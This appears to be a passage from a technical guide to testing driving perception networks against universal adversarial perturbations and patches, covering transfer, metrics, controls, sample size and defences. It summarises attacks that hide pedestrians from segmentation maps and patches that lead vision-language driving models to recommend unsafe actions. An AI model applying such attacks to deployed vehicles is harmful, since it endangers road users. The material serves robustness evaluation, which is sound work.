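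The new loss helps less here than it did on ImageNet, with an advantage of only 0.9 points at ε = 2. The weighting may be the reason. The printed formula sums the cross-entropy for segmentation over all 524,288 pixels, while the first-layer term is still a single logarithm and α stays at the 0.7 chosen for classifiers. Unless the code averages over the pixels, the first-layer term has almost no influence.

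This result also covers only one pair of networks in one direction, and it may be a favourable case for transfer. FCN-8s builds on VGG-16, one of the two networks that transferred perturbations fooled most easily in the ImageNet matrix. Hashemi and colleagues do not report transfer in the opposite direction.

### A pattern can transfer without its intended effect

*Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* reports two transfer tests that are easy to confuse. In the first, Metzen and colleagues took the patterns computed for FCN-8s on Cityscapes and added them to images from CamVid, another set of street scenes. They tested the same network, with no additional training on CamVid.

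| Pattern and measure | Cityscapes validation images | CamVid |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed scene: pixels that match the false map | 91.0% | 78% |
| Hidden class: pedestrian pixels hidden | 92% | 84.5% |
| Hidden class: background pixels kept | 86% | 79.6% |

Metzen and colleagues' patterns lost some of their effect but still did roughly what they were designed to do. This is encouraging for a tester whose recordings come from different streets, but the patterns were still tested on the network that supplied the gradients. *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* likewise treats the target's architecture and its data as separate influences on transfer, and a black-box test usually changes both at once.

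In the second test, Metzen and colleagues kept the Cityscapes images and changed the network to PSPNet. The fixed-scene pattern from FCN-8s cut PSPNet's mIoU from 75.8% to 8.8%, so its effect as an untargeted attack was devastating. But the overlap between PSPNet's output and the intended false scene was only 9.5%. (This figure is an intersection-over-union, which is stricter than the pixel agreement of 91.0% on FCN-8s, but the difference in measures can't account for such a gap.)

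It is easier to make a segmentation map wrong than to make it show a chosen false scene. The false scene needs a particular class in each place, and a faint texture that FCN-8s labels as a building may get a different label from PSPNet.

This limits what a tester can learn from a transferred pattern. Metzen and colleagues give no PSPNet result for the hidden-pedestrian pattern. If a sealed network still labelled pedestrians correctly under such a pattern computed on FCN-8s, the reason might be that the targeted effect did not transfer, rather than that the network is robust. An untargeted pattern is the safer choice, with the IoU for pedestrians reported separately from the mIoU.

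### Recent results with patches

Newer studies of transfer in driving mostly test patches, so they do not measure the transfer rate of a faint full-image pattern on the same networks. But they show that a black-box result depends strongly on how the tester builds the attack.

In *OmniPatch*, Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a patch on two segmentation networks, the convolutional PIDNet-S and the vision transformer SegFormer. The patch covers 1.9% of a Cityscapes frame. For the first ten passes they attacked only SegFormer, because earlier work had found transformers easier to disrupt with patches. For the next ten they attacked both networks and added a loss term that favours changes to the patch on which the two networks' gradients agree. They then compared the patch with an earlier one trained only on PIDNet-S, testing both on four networks not used in training.

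| Target model | mIoU without a patch | Random patch | Earlier patch | OmniPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-M | 86.8% | 86.2% | 86.2% | 73.9% |
| PIDNet-L | 90.4% | 90.0% | 89.8% | 75.3% |
| BiSeNetV1 | 71.5% | 70.6% | 71.2% | 64.1% |
| BiSeNetV2 | 69.1% | 68.5% | 68.5% | 60.4% |

The earlier patch lowered the mIoU of its own source model by nine points, but it lowered the mIoU of each of these four networks by less than one point, about as much as a random patch. OmniPatch lowered their mIoU by between 7 and 15 points, so anyone who had tested only with the earlier patch would have wrongly concluded that the four networks were robust to patches of this size.

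Much of the improvement came from the patch's position. Aggarwal and colleagues placed it in regions where SegFormer was least certain, around poles. When they put OmniPatch in the centre of the image instead, PIDNet-M kept an mIoU of 81.9%. Leaving out the gradient-agreement term weakened the attack on the four targets by only two to three points.

However, the "cross-architecture" claim is only partly tested. All four target models are convolutional, and two of them are larger versions of a source model. The only transformer tested, SegFormer, was also used to train the patch, so we don't know whether OmniPatch works on a transformer that it wasn't trained on.

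Fernandez and colleagues studied three vision-language driving models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, which describe the scene in words and recommend an action. They placed patches on a bus shelter and a billboard in a driving simulator. The attack succeeded on a frame if the model recommended the chosen unsafe action, such as accelerating towards a pedestrian on a crosswalk.

Their headline result is a transfer rate of 73% to 91%. This is not the share of frames in which the attack succeeds. For a patch from model *i* tested on model *j*, with *S* as the success rate, the transfer rate is

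$$T_{ij}=\frac{S_{ij}}{S_{ii}}$$

The Dolphins patch, for example, succeeded in 76.0% of frames on Dolphins and 58.3% on OmniDrive, which gives a transfer rate of 58.3 / 76.0, or 0.77. The table shows the success rates at the crosswalk and, in brackets, the transfer rates recomputed with this formula.

| Patch from | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% (0.77) | 62.1% (0.82) |
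| OmniDrive | 61.7% (0.73) | 84.4% | 68.5% (0.81) |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% (0.91) | 72.1% (1.01) | 71.7% |

One cell differs from the published matrix, which gives 0.85 for LeapVAD to OmniDrive. That value comes from dividing by OmniDrive's own 84.4% instead of LeapVAD's 71.7%, and the highway results contain the same error. The error affects Fernandez and colleagues' conclusion that OmniDrive's different image encoder partly isolates it from transferred attacks. Correcting the cell raises OmniDrive's average incoming transfer rate from 0.81 to 0.89, the highest of the three, which removes the evidence for isolation.

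The normalisation can give a weak attack a high transfer rate, because a patch that works poorly on its source has a small denominator. It also counts unsafe advice that a model would have given without the patch. Fernandez and colleagues recorded drives without a patch to measure this, but do not report the rates. If both models gave the unsafe advice in 20% of normal frames, the patch would account for 38.3 points on OmniDrive and 56 on Dolphins, and the transfer rate would fall from 0.77 to 0.68. Each cell is based on five simulated drives of about 8 to 12 frames each, too few for differences of a few points to be meaningful.

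These attacks still produced the intended output, whereas the attack meant to produce a false street scene failed to do so on PSPNet. The two results are compatible, since a recommendation is one of a handful of possible actions and a segmentation map contains hundreds of thousands of pixel labels.

### Choosing source models and reading the results

A tester should start with several networks that do the same job as the product and were trained on similar road scenes. They should differ in design and size and include at least one convolutional network and one transformer. Image classifiers can add variety. *Towards cross-task universal perturbation against black-box object detectors in autonomous driving* uses patterns from ImageNet classifiers to attack object detectors.

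The tester then computes one pattern on each source and another on all of them together. Poursaeed and colleagues found that joint optimisation transfers better than training on one network, but it isn't always the strongest option. Fernandez and colleagues optimised one patch on all three driving models, and it succeeded in 64.3% of frames on Dolphins, 69.8% on OmniDrive and 63.5% on LeapVAD. On each model, the better of the two patches transferred from the other models was slightly more effective, even though the joint patch had been trained partly on the target.

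Before testing the product, the tester should fill in the whole matrix for the source models. The diagonal shows whether each attack works on the network it was built on, and if an entry there is weak, the tester needs a better optimiser. Next, the tester treats each source model in turn as a black box and compares the best pattern transferred from the others with the white-box result. In the ImageNet matrix, the best transferred pattern falls short of the white-box result by 7 points for VGG-19, 10 for VGG-16, 14 for ResNet-18 and 40 for ResNet-152. These gaps vary too much for a fixed correction to turn a black-box result into a white-box estimate.

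Sources should be compared within a column, where the target stays the same. Row averages are misleading because each one leaves out a different target network. In the ImageNet matrix, for example, ResNet-18's average includes both of the easy VGG targets, while VGG-16's includes only one of them and both ResNets.

The tester reports the product's result for every pattern and uses the result for the most damaging pattern as the main figure. An average would let the tester make the product look better by adding source models whose patterns do little damage. The tester also compares each pattern with random noise of the same size, because a pattern that does no more damage than noise has not transferred.

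A perturbation built on another network can fail for reasons other than the robustness of the network under test. The source networks may have been unsuitable, as the three shallower networks were for ResNet-152. The attack may have been weak, like the patch that preceded OmniPatch. The product may resize or crop its images before the network receives them, and Xu and Singh showed that a shift of two pixels can disable a standard pattern. None of these obstacles would stop an attacker who obtained the network's weights.

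When a laboratory tests many products with one fixed set of perturbations, a product that resembles one of the networks they were built on may do worse than an equally fragile product of unusual design. The set therefore can't rank the products fairly, though it can expose weaknesses. A supplier who wants credit for robustness could run the laboratory's white-box attack in-house and hand over the resulting pattern, which the laboratory can then check on the sealed product without seeing the weights.

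## Measuring and reporting the effect

A pattern that erases nearly every pedestrian from a segmentation map can leave the mIoU almost unchanged. Another pattern can push a detector's score close to zero even though every pedestrian still has a box. Whether a network seems to pass can therefore depend on the metric.

### Labels or the clean prediction

A metric compares the output under perturbation either with the correct labels or with the network's own output on the clean image. The fooling rate uses the clean output. Mopuri and colleagues extend it to other tasks with a generalised fooling rate. If *M* is any performance metric with maximum *R*, *y* the clean output and *y<sub>r</sub>* the output under the pattern, then

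$$\mathrm{GFR}(M)=\frac{R-M(y_r,\,y)}{R}$$

When *M* is mIoU, the rate is one minus the overlap between the network's segmentation maps with and without the pattern. Like the fooling rate, it measures only the change the pattern causes, so a poor network gets a good result if its output hardly changes, for example because it never finds pedestrians even without the pattern.

Suppose a set of frames contains 1,000 pedestrians and the network detects 800 of them. With the pattern added, it detects 400 of those 800, plus 50 that it had missed before. Recall against the labels falls from 80% to 45%, and the pattern hides half of the pedestrians in the clean prediction. A report should give both results, because recall measures how well the network still works and the share of hidden pedestrians measures how much the pattern changed the network's output.

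Teli and Oh remove images that the detector already gets wrong. A tester who does the same should report how many images they removed, because those scenes are likely to be the difficult ones.

| Metric | Reference | What it counts | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling rate | Clean prediction | Images whose predicted class changes | Whether the new class is wrong, and how much the error matters |
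| Q | Labels | Share of the clean mIoU that remains | The loss of a single class; a low clean mIoU |
| Per-class recall | Labels | Share of a class's pixels or objects that the network finds | False alarms |
| Pixels hidden | Clean prediction | Share of a class's predicted pixels that lose their label | The number of objects hidden; objects already missed |
| Mean average precision | Usually labels | Missed objects and false alarms, over all confidence thresholds | Whether an object vanished or its box only shifted |
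| Images with a surviving detection | Either | Images in which the detector still finds at least one object | Every other object in those images |
| Images with a lost object | Either | Images in which at least one object has no box | How many objects the detector lost |

### The ratio Q and the class average

Bär and colleagues summarise an attack on a segmentation network with the ratio

$$Q=\frac{\mathrm{mIoU}_{\text{perturbed}}}{\mathrm{mIoU}_{\text{clean}}}$$

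A Q of 1 means the mIoU has not changed. Dividing by the clean value makes networks of different quality easier to compare, but it discards the absolute mIoU. If one network's mIoU falls from 80% to 40% and another's from 50% to 30%, the second has the higher Q (0.6 against 0.5), although the first labels the street better both with and without the pattern.

The averaging over classes is a bigger problem. Take the FCN-8s network from the hidden-pedestrian study, which has 19 classes and a clean mIoU of 64.8%. Suppose, for illustration, that a pattern lowers the pedestrian IoU from 60% to 5% and leaves all other classes as they were. The average loses 55 / 19, or 2.9 points, so

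$$Q=\frac{64.8-2.9}{64.8}\approx 0.96$$

The network now detects almost no pedestrians, yet it keeps 96% of its score. In practice, the lost pixels become false positives for another class, but there are too few of them to matter much for large classes such as road or building. Slightly less accurate edges on all 19 classes would give the same Q.

Pixel accuracy is an even worse measure, because if pedestrians cover half a percent of the frame, misclassifying all of their pixels lowers it by only half a percentage point. *Just Drive* (2021) notes that the rarer classes are often the most important for human safety, and examines the IoU of each class as well as the mean.

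Even a per-class IoU combines missed pixels and false positives in one number. Suppose 100 pixels belong to pedestrians and the network finds 60 of them, with 20 false positives. One pattern cuts the correct pixels to 30, which gives an IoU of 30 / 120. Another keeps all 60 but raises the false positives to 140, which gives 60 / 240. The IoU is 25% in both cases, but recall, the share of true pedestrian pixels found, is 30% in the first and still 60% in the second. The first pattern hides pedestrians from the network, while the second makes it detect pedestrians who aren't there, which may cause needless braking.

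The "pixels hidden" measure in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* uses the network's prediction on the clean image as its reference. It therefore counts the removal of a false pedestrian as a success and leaves out real pedestrians whom the network had already missed. Because a person 10 metres away covers about 25 times as many pixels as the same person at 50 metres, a pattern could also hide every distant pedestrian and barely change the score. The remedy is to count people as well as pixels, and to report recall separately for several ranges of distance or apparent size.

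### Where the wrong pixels lie

A thousand wrong pixels along the edges of buildings matter less than a thousand in one block on the road ahead. Cheng, Knoll and Liao (2021), in *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, propose a test that accounts for this. It first ignores errors outside a critical region of the image. It also ignores errors on the border between two objects where the network chose the class on the other side, provided the planning software keeps a large enough safety margin. The test then moves a square window across the image and labels the result "unsafe" if the share of wrong pixels inside the window exceeds a threshold.

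The smallest window should match the smallest dangerous object. In an example by Cheng and colleagues, a 10-metre object 50 metres away fills the height of a 1,080-pixel image, so one pixel corresponds to about 0.93 centimetres and a single wrong pixel is harmless. Larger windows need checking too. In another of their examples, no 2-by-2-pixel window contains more than one error (25%), but a 3-by-3 window contains four (44%), so only the larger window exceeds a threshold of 40%.

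The kind of confusion matters as well. Labelling a car as a bus is tolerable, but labelling it as road isn't, and the mIoU treats the two alike. Shaik, Malreddy and colleagues (2023), in *IDD-AW*, arrange their classes in a tree with four levels and subtract a penalty that grows with the distance between the true and the predicted class. For an important class *c*, the safe IoU is

$$\mathrm{IoU}^{\text{safe}}_c=\mathrm{IoU}_c-\sum_{s\neq c}\frac{d(c,s)}{4}\cdot\frac{|\text{pixels of } c \text{ labelled } s|}{|\text{pixels that are } c \text{ or labelled } c|}$$

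where *d* is the tree distance. Suppose the network labels 60 of 100 truck pixels correctly, produces no false positives and calls the other 40 "bus", at distance 1. The safe IoU is 60% − 10%, or 50%. If it makes the same number of errors on a motorcycle and calls the 40 pixels "sidewalk", at distance 3, the safe IoU drops to 30%.

The penalties depend on how someone drew the class tree, so the plain confusion counts belong in the report too. For a pedestrian test, the most useful count is the number of pedestrian pixels that the model relabels as road under the perturbation.

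### When a detector has lost an object

Mean average precision, the usual score for detectors, can exaggerate an attack's effect. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows images in which the score fell almost to zero although the detector missed nobody completely. In some images the detector had split one person into several overlapping boxes, and in others it had drawn a box around only part of the person. Since a box normally has to reach an IoU of 0.5 with the true box to count as a detection, these boxes counted as false alarms and the person as missed.

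Cao and colleagues count a pedestrian as hidden only if no predicted box overlaps the true one at all. An attack on an image succeeds if it hides at least one pedestrian. They reason that a car would still slow down if it detected only part of a person. That is plausible, though a box that ends at the waist might place the person at the wrong distance. The rule can also understate an attack in a crowd, where a neighbour's box may overlap a person the detector has missed.

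Teli and Oh's image-level measure counts an image as resilient if even one detection remains. If a pattern hides nine of ten pedestrians, their measure counts the image as a success for the detector, while the measure of Cao and colleagues counts it as a success for the attack. Counting individual pedestrians avoids both extremes. Teli and Oh's name for their measure, the "blind degree", is easy to misread because a high value means that the detector still finds objects.

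Reports should break down false boxes by class. *Adversarial Tracking* (2026) tests a universal pattern with ε = 8 on two detectors that supply a tracker. The pattern clearly lowered the tracking accuracy, which falls with both missed objects and false boxes. But the false boxes were small and dense, and most were labelled as birds by one detector and as chairs by the other. A driving system that tracks vehicles would often filter out such boxes, so part of the measured drop in accuracy might not affect the planner.

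### Weighting errors by distance and braking

*A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) points out that IoU, recall and mean average precision became widespread because they suit any task, and that this same generality prevents them from showing whether a detector is good enough for driving. Several published metrics weight each error by its likely consequences. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) weights precision and recall by an object's distance, whether its path collides with the vehicle's, and the time to collision. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) marks a missed object as critical if it is within the vehicle's required safety distance.

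Distance alone is a poor guide. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, calculate how hard the car would have to brake. For an object at distance *R* that does not accelerate, a closing speed Δ*v* and a reaction time *t*, the required deceleration is

$$a=\frac{\Delta v^2}{2\,(R-\Delta v\,t)}$$

They set *t* to 0.3 seconds and treat a braking demand below 2 m/s² as safe and one above 6 m/s² as an imminent danger. For a pedestrian standing 50 metres ahead, a car at 30 km/h needs to brake at only 0.7 m/s². At 100 km/h it needs 9.3 m/s², close to the limit of emergency braking. A missed object's score is the highest braking demand while the system misses it. A phantom object's score is the average braking demand multiplied by how long the phantom lasts, which gives the speed lost for no reason.

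This weighting can reverse a ranking. On the nuScenes driving data, one lidar system produced 36,239 phantom cars and a second produced 40,172. The first caused more unnecessary braking because its phantoms lasted longer. Its total speed loss was 60,242 m/s, compared with 39,955 m/s for the second.

Across all the systems and both datasets they tested, Kaul and colleagues found that 65% to 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. But about 90% of the missed cars that their method rated critical on nuScenes were outside the vehicle's path, because the method ignores lanes and maps. They recommend using the scores to find cases worth examining, not to certify safety. They tested ordinary perception errors, so the percentages may not hold under an adversarial pattern.

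*EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the criticality of each object by the likely severity of a collision. It gives the worst miss 16 times the weight of any other, and the second worst four times. If a detector misses one of ten objects, all of the highest criticality, and the missed object also has the highest severity, recall is 90% but the object score is 1 − 16 / 28, or about 0.43. The weighting keeps a single serious miss from being averaged out, but the factors 16 and 4 are a design choice, so a report should list the misses behind the score.

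### Controls

Clean frames serve as the baseline and must go through the same resizing, rounding and compression as the perturbed frames. Otherwise, the tester will attribute errors caused by the processing to the perturbation.

Random noise of equal size shows how much of the damage any disturbance of that size would do. Mopuri and colleagues drew noise values uniformly between −10 and 10, and this noise fooled ImageNet classifiers on 8% to 13% of images. This control is slightly too weak because uniform noise has a typical size of 10/√3, or 5.8 grey levels, whereas a computed pattern often has most of its values at or near the limit of 10. Noise that is randomly either −10 or +10 is a fairer control. A mirrored copy of the pattern is also a useful control because it keeps the pattern's values and texture. If the mirrored copy does as much damage, the network is sensitive to that texture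 in general and the exact pattern hardly matters.

For visible patches, the control has to separate the effect of the printed pattern from the effect of covering part of the scene. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses grey, white and random-noise patches for this.

Image-specific perturbations with the same budget show how much damage is possible when the pattern can adapt to each frame. If they do less harm than the universal pattern, as happened on the steering network CILRS, the tester needs to optimise them further.

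The last control is to test the pattern on images from locations that were not used to compute it. At ε = 5, Metzen and colleagues' pattern hid 93% of pedestrian pixels in its training images but 81% in new ones. Shaik and colleagues split their images by drive, but separate drives can pass the same buildings, so a split by city is safer.

### What 500 frames can show

Suppose the tester adds a pattern to 500 frames, the size of the Cityscapes validation set, and the network fails on none of them. If the true failure rate is *p* and the frames are independent, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>500</sup>. Setting it to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

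$$p=1-0.05^{1/500}\approx 0.6\%$$

At 20 frames per second, a rate of 0.6% would still mean a failure about every eight seconds on average. The bound applies only to this perturbation and to frames drawn from the same kind of traffic.

Frames are rarely independent. Say the 500 come from 50 sequences of ten, and the outcomes of two frames from the same sequence have a correlation ρ of 0.5. With *m* frames per sequence, the number of independent frames that carry the same information is roughly

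$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}=\frac{500}{1+9\cdot 0.5}\approx 91$$

The bound on the failure rate rises from 0.6% to about 3.2%. Recording longer sequences hardly helps, because at this correlation 50 sequences of any length are equivalent to at most 100 independent frames. Taking five frames from each of 100 sequences also gives 500 frames, but these are equivalent to about 167 independent frames.

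A test without failures gives no estimate of ρ, because every outcome is the same. Counting each sequence once is then the cautious choice, and it gives a bound of 5.8%.

The same correction applies when the network fails. With a measured failure rate of 30%, the 95% interval is about 4 points either way for 500 independent frames and more than 9 points for 91. The interval for the mIoU has no simple formula because the mIoU pools pixels over all frames. The tester can instead draw 50 sequences at random with replacement, recompute the mIoU, and repeat this a few thousand times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the results is an approximate confidence interval. Each draw has to keep whole sequences together and should use the same sequences for the clean, noisy and perturbed results.

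### Why one pattern is too few

Testing one perturbation on more frames measures its effect more precisely but does not show how another perturbation would perform. For conclusions about perturbations in general, the sample size is one, however many frames the test uses.

The choice of attack method alone can decide the result. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025), one classifier of car photographs was 44.3% accurate under one attack, 14.2% under another and 0% under several more. Testers also cannot always tell in advance which attack is stronger. Bär and colleagues found that a one-step attack on ICNet did more damage than its iterative version, although earlier work on image classification had found the opposite.

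The tester should therefore vary the random seed, the method and, for a black-box test, the source model. Transferred patterns are also useful in a white-box test, because if one does more damage than the patterns computed on the network itself, the white-box optimisation has failed.

The worst result remains the main figure, but the report should give the average with it, because the average shows what one more run would probably have produced. If the worst of ten runs is far worse than the others, the search probably hasn't finished, and more runs may produce an even worse result. The report also has to state the number of patterns, since the worst of 50 isn't comparable with the worst of five.

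Testing several patterns also raises the upper bound on the failure rate when no failures are observed. If 12 patterns each cause no failures in 500 independent frames, the 95% confidence bound that holds for all 12 together is about 1.1%, compared with 0.6% for a single pattern. This bound covers only the patterns tested, and an optimiser might still find another that causes failures.

### A reporting checklist with an invented example

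The left column lists what a report should contain. Everything in the right column and all the results in the next table are invented.

| Item to report | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out whether one pattern can hide pedestrians in most frames |
| Network and processing | Segmentation network, version 4.2, 19 classes; frames of 1,024 by 512 pixels from the production camera |
| Access | White-box |
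| Perturbation rule | Maximum norm; ε = 2, 5 and 10; values rounded and clipped; results below for ε = 5 |
| Search | Hidden-pedestrian loss; gradient ascent and a generator with five seeds each, plus one pattern from each of two other networks; 12 patterns per budget |
| Frames for computing | 3,000 frames from 300 drives in six cities |
| Frames for choosing the worst pattern | 500 frames from two other cities |
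| Frames for reporting | 50 sequences of ten frames from two further cities |
| Definition of a loss | The network labels at least half of a pedestrian's pixels correctly in the clean frame and less than a tenth under the pattern |
| Relevance | Only pedestrians who would require braking of more than 2 m/s²; 120 cases, counted once per frame |
| Exclusions | 14 further relevant cases, which did not meet the clean-frame condition |
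| Uncertainty | 95% intervals from redrawing whole sequences |
| Acceptance limit | At most 5% of relevant pedestrians lost, fixed before the test |
| Records | Code, seeds, all 12 patterns and the list of frames |

| Invented result at ε = 5 | mIoU | Q | Pedestrian IoU | Pedestrian pixel recall | Relevant pedestrians lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean frames | 64.8% | 1.00 | 60% | 75% | 0 of 120 |
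| Random noise, each value −5 or +5 | 63.5% | 0.98 | 57% | 72% | 2 of 120 |
| Universal patterns, average of 12 | 62.6% | 0.97 | 24% | 30% | 61 of 120 |
| Universal pattern, worst of 12 | 61.3% | 0.95 | 5% | 6% | 104 of 120 |
| Image-specific perturbations | 61.6% | 0.95 | 1% | 1% | 119 of 120 |

The main result in this example is 104 of 120, or 87%, with an invented interval of 77% to 95%. A reader who looked only at the Q column would see a difference of 0.03 between the worst pattern and random noise.

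## What a pass and a failure show

In the invented example, the worst pattern hid 104 of 120 relevant pedestrians. This failure proves that a damaging pattern exists within the budget, regardless of how the tester found it. Anyone who has the network, the pattern and the frames can repeat the count. If all 12 patterns had stayed below the 5% limit, the network would have passed, but the tester would know only that 12 searches had found no pattern that reached it.

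Let *D(r)* be the damage that pattern *r* does on the test frames, for instance the share of pedestrians lost. Then

$$D(r_{\text{found}})\le\max_{\|r\|_p\le\varepsilon}D(r)$$

The test measures the left side, while a robustness claim is about the right side. If the left side exceeds the acceptance limit, the right side does too, but when the left side is below the limit, the right side may still be far above it.

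### Universal patterns and single images

Because an image-specific attack can always use the universal pattern, the worst image-specific perturbation does at least as much damage with the same budget. With ℓ as the loss, Mummadi, Brox and Metzen express the relation as

$$\mathbb{E}_x[\ell(x)]\ \le\ \max_r\,\mathbb{E}_x[\ell(x+r)]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\max_r\,\ell(x+r)\big]$$

For the same limit on perturbation size, the average loss under the worst universal pattern is at least the average loss on clean images and at most the average loss under the worst perturbation for each image. If image-specific perturbations can break at most 3% of the frames, no universal pattern can break more than 3%.

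Even if image-specific attacks break every frame in a test set, there may be no universal pattern that breaks them all. Suppose pattern A breaks only one frame, pattern B breaks only another, and no other pattern breaks either. An image-specific attack can break both frames by using a different pattern on each, but a universal attack uses the same pattern on both and so breaks at most one.

If no perturbation of a given size can fool a network on any image, no universal perturbation of that size can either. But passing an image-specific test shows only that the search didn't find a damaging perturbation, so a damaging universal one may still exist.

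### Training against shared patterns

Adversarial training normally computes a new perturbation for each training image and trains the network to label the perturbed image correctly. In shared adversarial training, Mummadi and colleagues split each batch into groups and compute one perturbation per group from the combined gradients of its images. A group size of one is ordinary adversarial training, and larger groups produce perturbations closer to a universal one. Shared training takes the same computing time as ordinary adversarial training because the number of gradient computations per image doesn't change.

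Robustness here is the smallest perturbation size at which a successful attack was found, so higher is better. On CIFAR-10, a normally trained network classified 93.25% of clean images correctly, and a universal pattern of 14.9 grey levels made it misclassify 75% of the test images. Training with groups of 64 raised that threshold to 22.7 with no loss of clean accuracy, or to 44.1 with clean accuracy at 90%. At equal accuracy, ordinary adversarial training gave a threshold only about five grey levels lower. On 200 ImageNet classes, the threshold rose from 8.4 to 25.6 while clean accuracy fell from 77.6% to 72.7%.

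The Cityscapes experiments used the FCN-8s design, with training settings chosen to keep the clean mIoU at roughly 45%. A targeted attack succeeded if it made 95% of the pixel predictions match a fixed false scene, and an untargeted attack succeeded if it made 95% of them wrong. The last three columns give the smallest successful perturbation budget in grey levels.

| Training | Clean mIoU | Image-specific attack | Universal, false scene | Universal, untargeted |
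|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 49.3% | about 3 | 19.9 | 8.5 |
| Ordinary adversarial | about 45% | 11 | 62.5 | 25 |
| Shared adversarial | about 45% | 5.9 | 111.7 | 47.8 |

Which of the two hardened networks is more robust depends on the attack. The network with shared training resists universal patterns better, but image-specific perturbations of about six grey levels can still replace almost all of its output. A test with universal perturbations at ε = 10 would not detect this weakness.

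Mummadi and colleagues' explanation is that an image-specific perturbation can both add false structure and erase real structure, such as the edges of a windowsill. A universal perturbation has to add structure, because one fixed pattern can't erase edges that are in different places in each image. Shared training therefore mostly trains the network to ignore added structure.

The comparison has limits. The researchers tested the universal patterns on only 16 images, and stronger attacks might succeed at smaller budgets. They also trained the shared version with a budget of 30 grey levels and the ordinary version with 8, so sharing isn't the only difference between them. At 111.7 grey levels, the pattern dominates the original street scene, so the correct labels are no longer clear.

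Shafahi and colleagues proposed a related defence, universal adversarial training. It updates a single pattern together with the network's weights throughout training, instead of computing a new pattern for every batch. Mummadi and colleagues question whether a pattern updated in such small steps can keep up with the changing weights.

### How a fragile network can pass

A search that stops after too few iterations, or takes steps that are too small, finds a perturbation that does less damage than the budget allows. A clear change in the result with more passes or a different step size is a sign of this problem.

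Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, show how large this error can be. They re-tested segmentation networks that earlier papers had presented as robust. They ran ten image-specific attacks on every image at ε = 8 and kept the most damaging result for each.

The table covers DeepLabv3, a common segmentation network, on half-resolution Cityscapes frames. DDC-AT and SegPGD-AT are forms of adversarial training that normally mix clean and perturbed images in equal parts. The last column is for training on perturbed images only. The scores are mIoU, computed for each image and then averaged.

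| Attack | Normal training | DDC-AT | SegPGD-AT | SegPGD-AT, all perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2% | 49.6% | 45.9% | 32.7% |
| DAG, small steps | 5.5% | 45.3% | 27.7% | 32.8% |
| DAG, steps three times as large | 1.0% | 20.8% | 9.3% | 32.8% |
| All ten attacks | 0.00% | 0.02% | 0.00% | 21.8% |

Tripling the step size of DAG (dense adversary generation) removes more than half of the score that DDC-AT retains against small steps, and the ten attacks together remove all of it. A tester who had used only DAG with small steps would have wrongly concluded that DDC-AT gives excellent protection. In the last column, both versions of DAG leave the score slightly above its clean value, so the attack isn't working there at all.

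Cross-entropy is a poor loss for both targeted and untargeted attacks on segmentation, because pixels that are already wrong can keep the attack from changing the rest. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023), Croce, Singh and Hein therefore removed wrong pixels from the loss and gave rare classes more weight.

They compared this loss with SegPGD, an earlier attack, on one of their own hardened networks, using general photographs and ε = 12. After 300 iterations, the mIoU was 15.8% under SegPGD and 6.7% under the new loss. Two signs of a poor loss are that its value keeps rising while the number of wrong pixels doesn't, and that another loss does much more damage with the same budget and iterations.

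Rounding, random processing or saturated units can make the gradient zero or misleading even though small input changes still affect the output. A gradient-based attack then searches in useless directions, and the model may pass without being robust. One sign of this is that a pattern transferred from another model, or a search that uses no gradients, does more damage than the white-box attack.

A one-step attack that works better than its iterative version is another sign, but not a conclusive one, because it also happened on the undefended ICNet. Bär and colleagues cite a suspicion that the effect comes from the Cityscapes data, since it did not appear in earlier experiments on a second dataset.

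Testing very large budgets can also reveal a faulty search. At ε = 255, adding 255 to every pixel value turns every frame white, so the network has to give the same output for all of them. If the damage levels off at a much smaller budget, the search is faulty.

An engineer can compute a set of universal perturbations, train the network on them and find that they no longer fool it. The pass is false if a new perturbation, computed for the retrained network, still fools it.

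Mummadi and colleagues report that such defences improve robustness only slightly, probably because the network overfits to the patterns it has seen. On CIFAR-10, they found that two defences of this kind gave a worse balance of accuracy and robustness than ordinary adversarial training and took 16 to 20 times as long per training pass.

The segmentation re-tests used image-specific attacks, so they don't prove that a universal pattern would break the same networks. But a universal attack uses similar losses and optimisers, and it can fail for the same reasons.

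A network that keeps some of its score under strong attacks may still miss the objects that matter. Halmosi and colleagues attacked one of the hardened networks released by Croce and colleagues. Its mIoU fell from 72.1% to 32.8% when they pooled the pixels of all images in the usual way, but from 74.1% to 13.2% when they computed the mIoU per image. The per-image score gives more influence to small objects, which on a road would include distant pedestrians. In the example images, the attacks deleted small birds, while a large one survived better.

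Newer training methods need the same scrutiny. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, train on perturbations that start at sensitive pixels, chosen using the network's confidence, and spread to pixels with higher confidence. They report better robustness than existing methods, but DDC-AT also looked robust until it was tested against stronger attacks.

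### Why filters need an adaptive attack

An engineer can put a filter in front of the network to remove the perturbation without retraining it. Bär and colleagues tried two such filters. Non-local means replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels in a 9-by-9 window, giving the most weight to those whose surroundings resemble the surroundings of the original pixel. Image quilting replaces each 5-by-5 patch with a similar one from a library of a million patches taken from clean street images.

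Against the universal pattern that had removed pedestrians and cars from ICNet's maps, non-local means restored more of the mIoU than quilting did on the whole Cityscapes validation set, and the two filters together restored the most. Against image-specific perturbations that hide one class, quilting did better than non-local means, and the combination was again the best.

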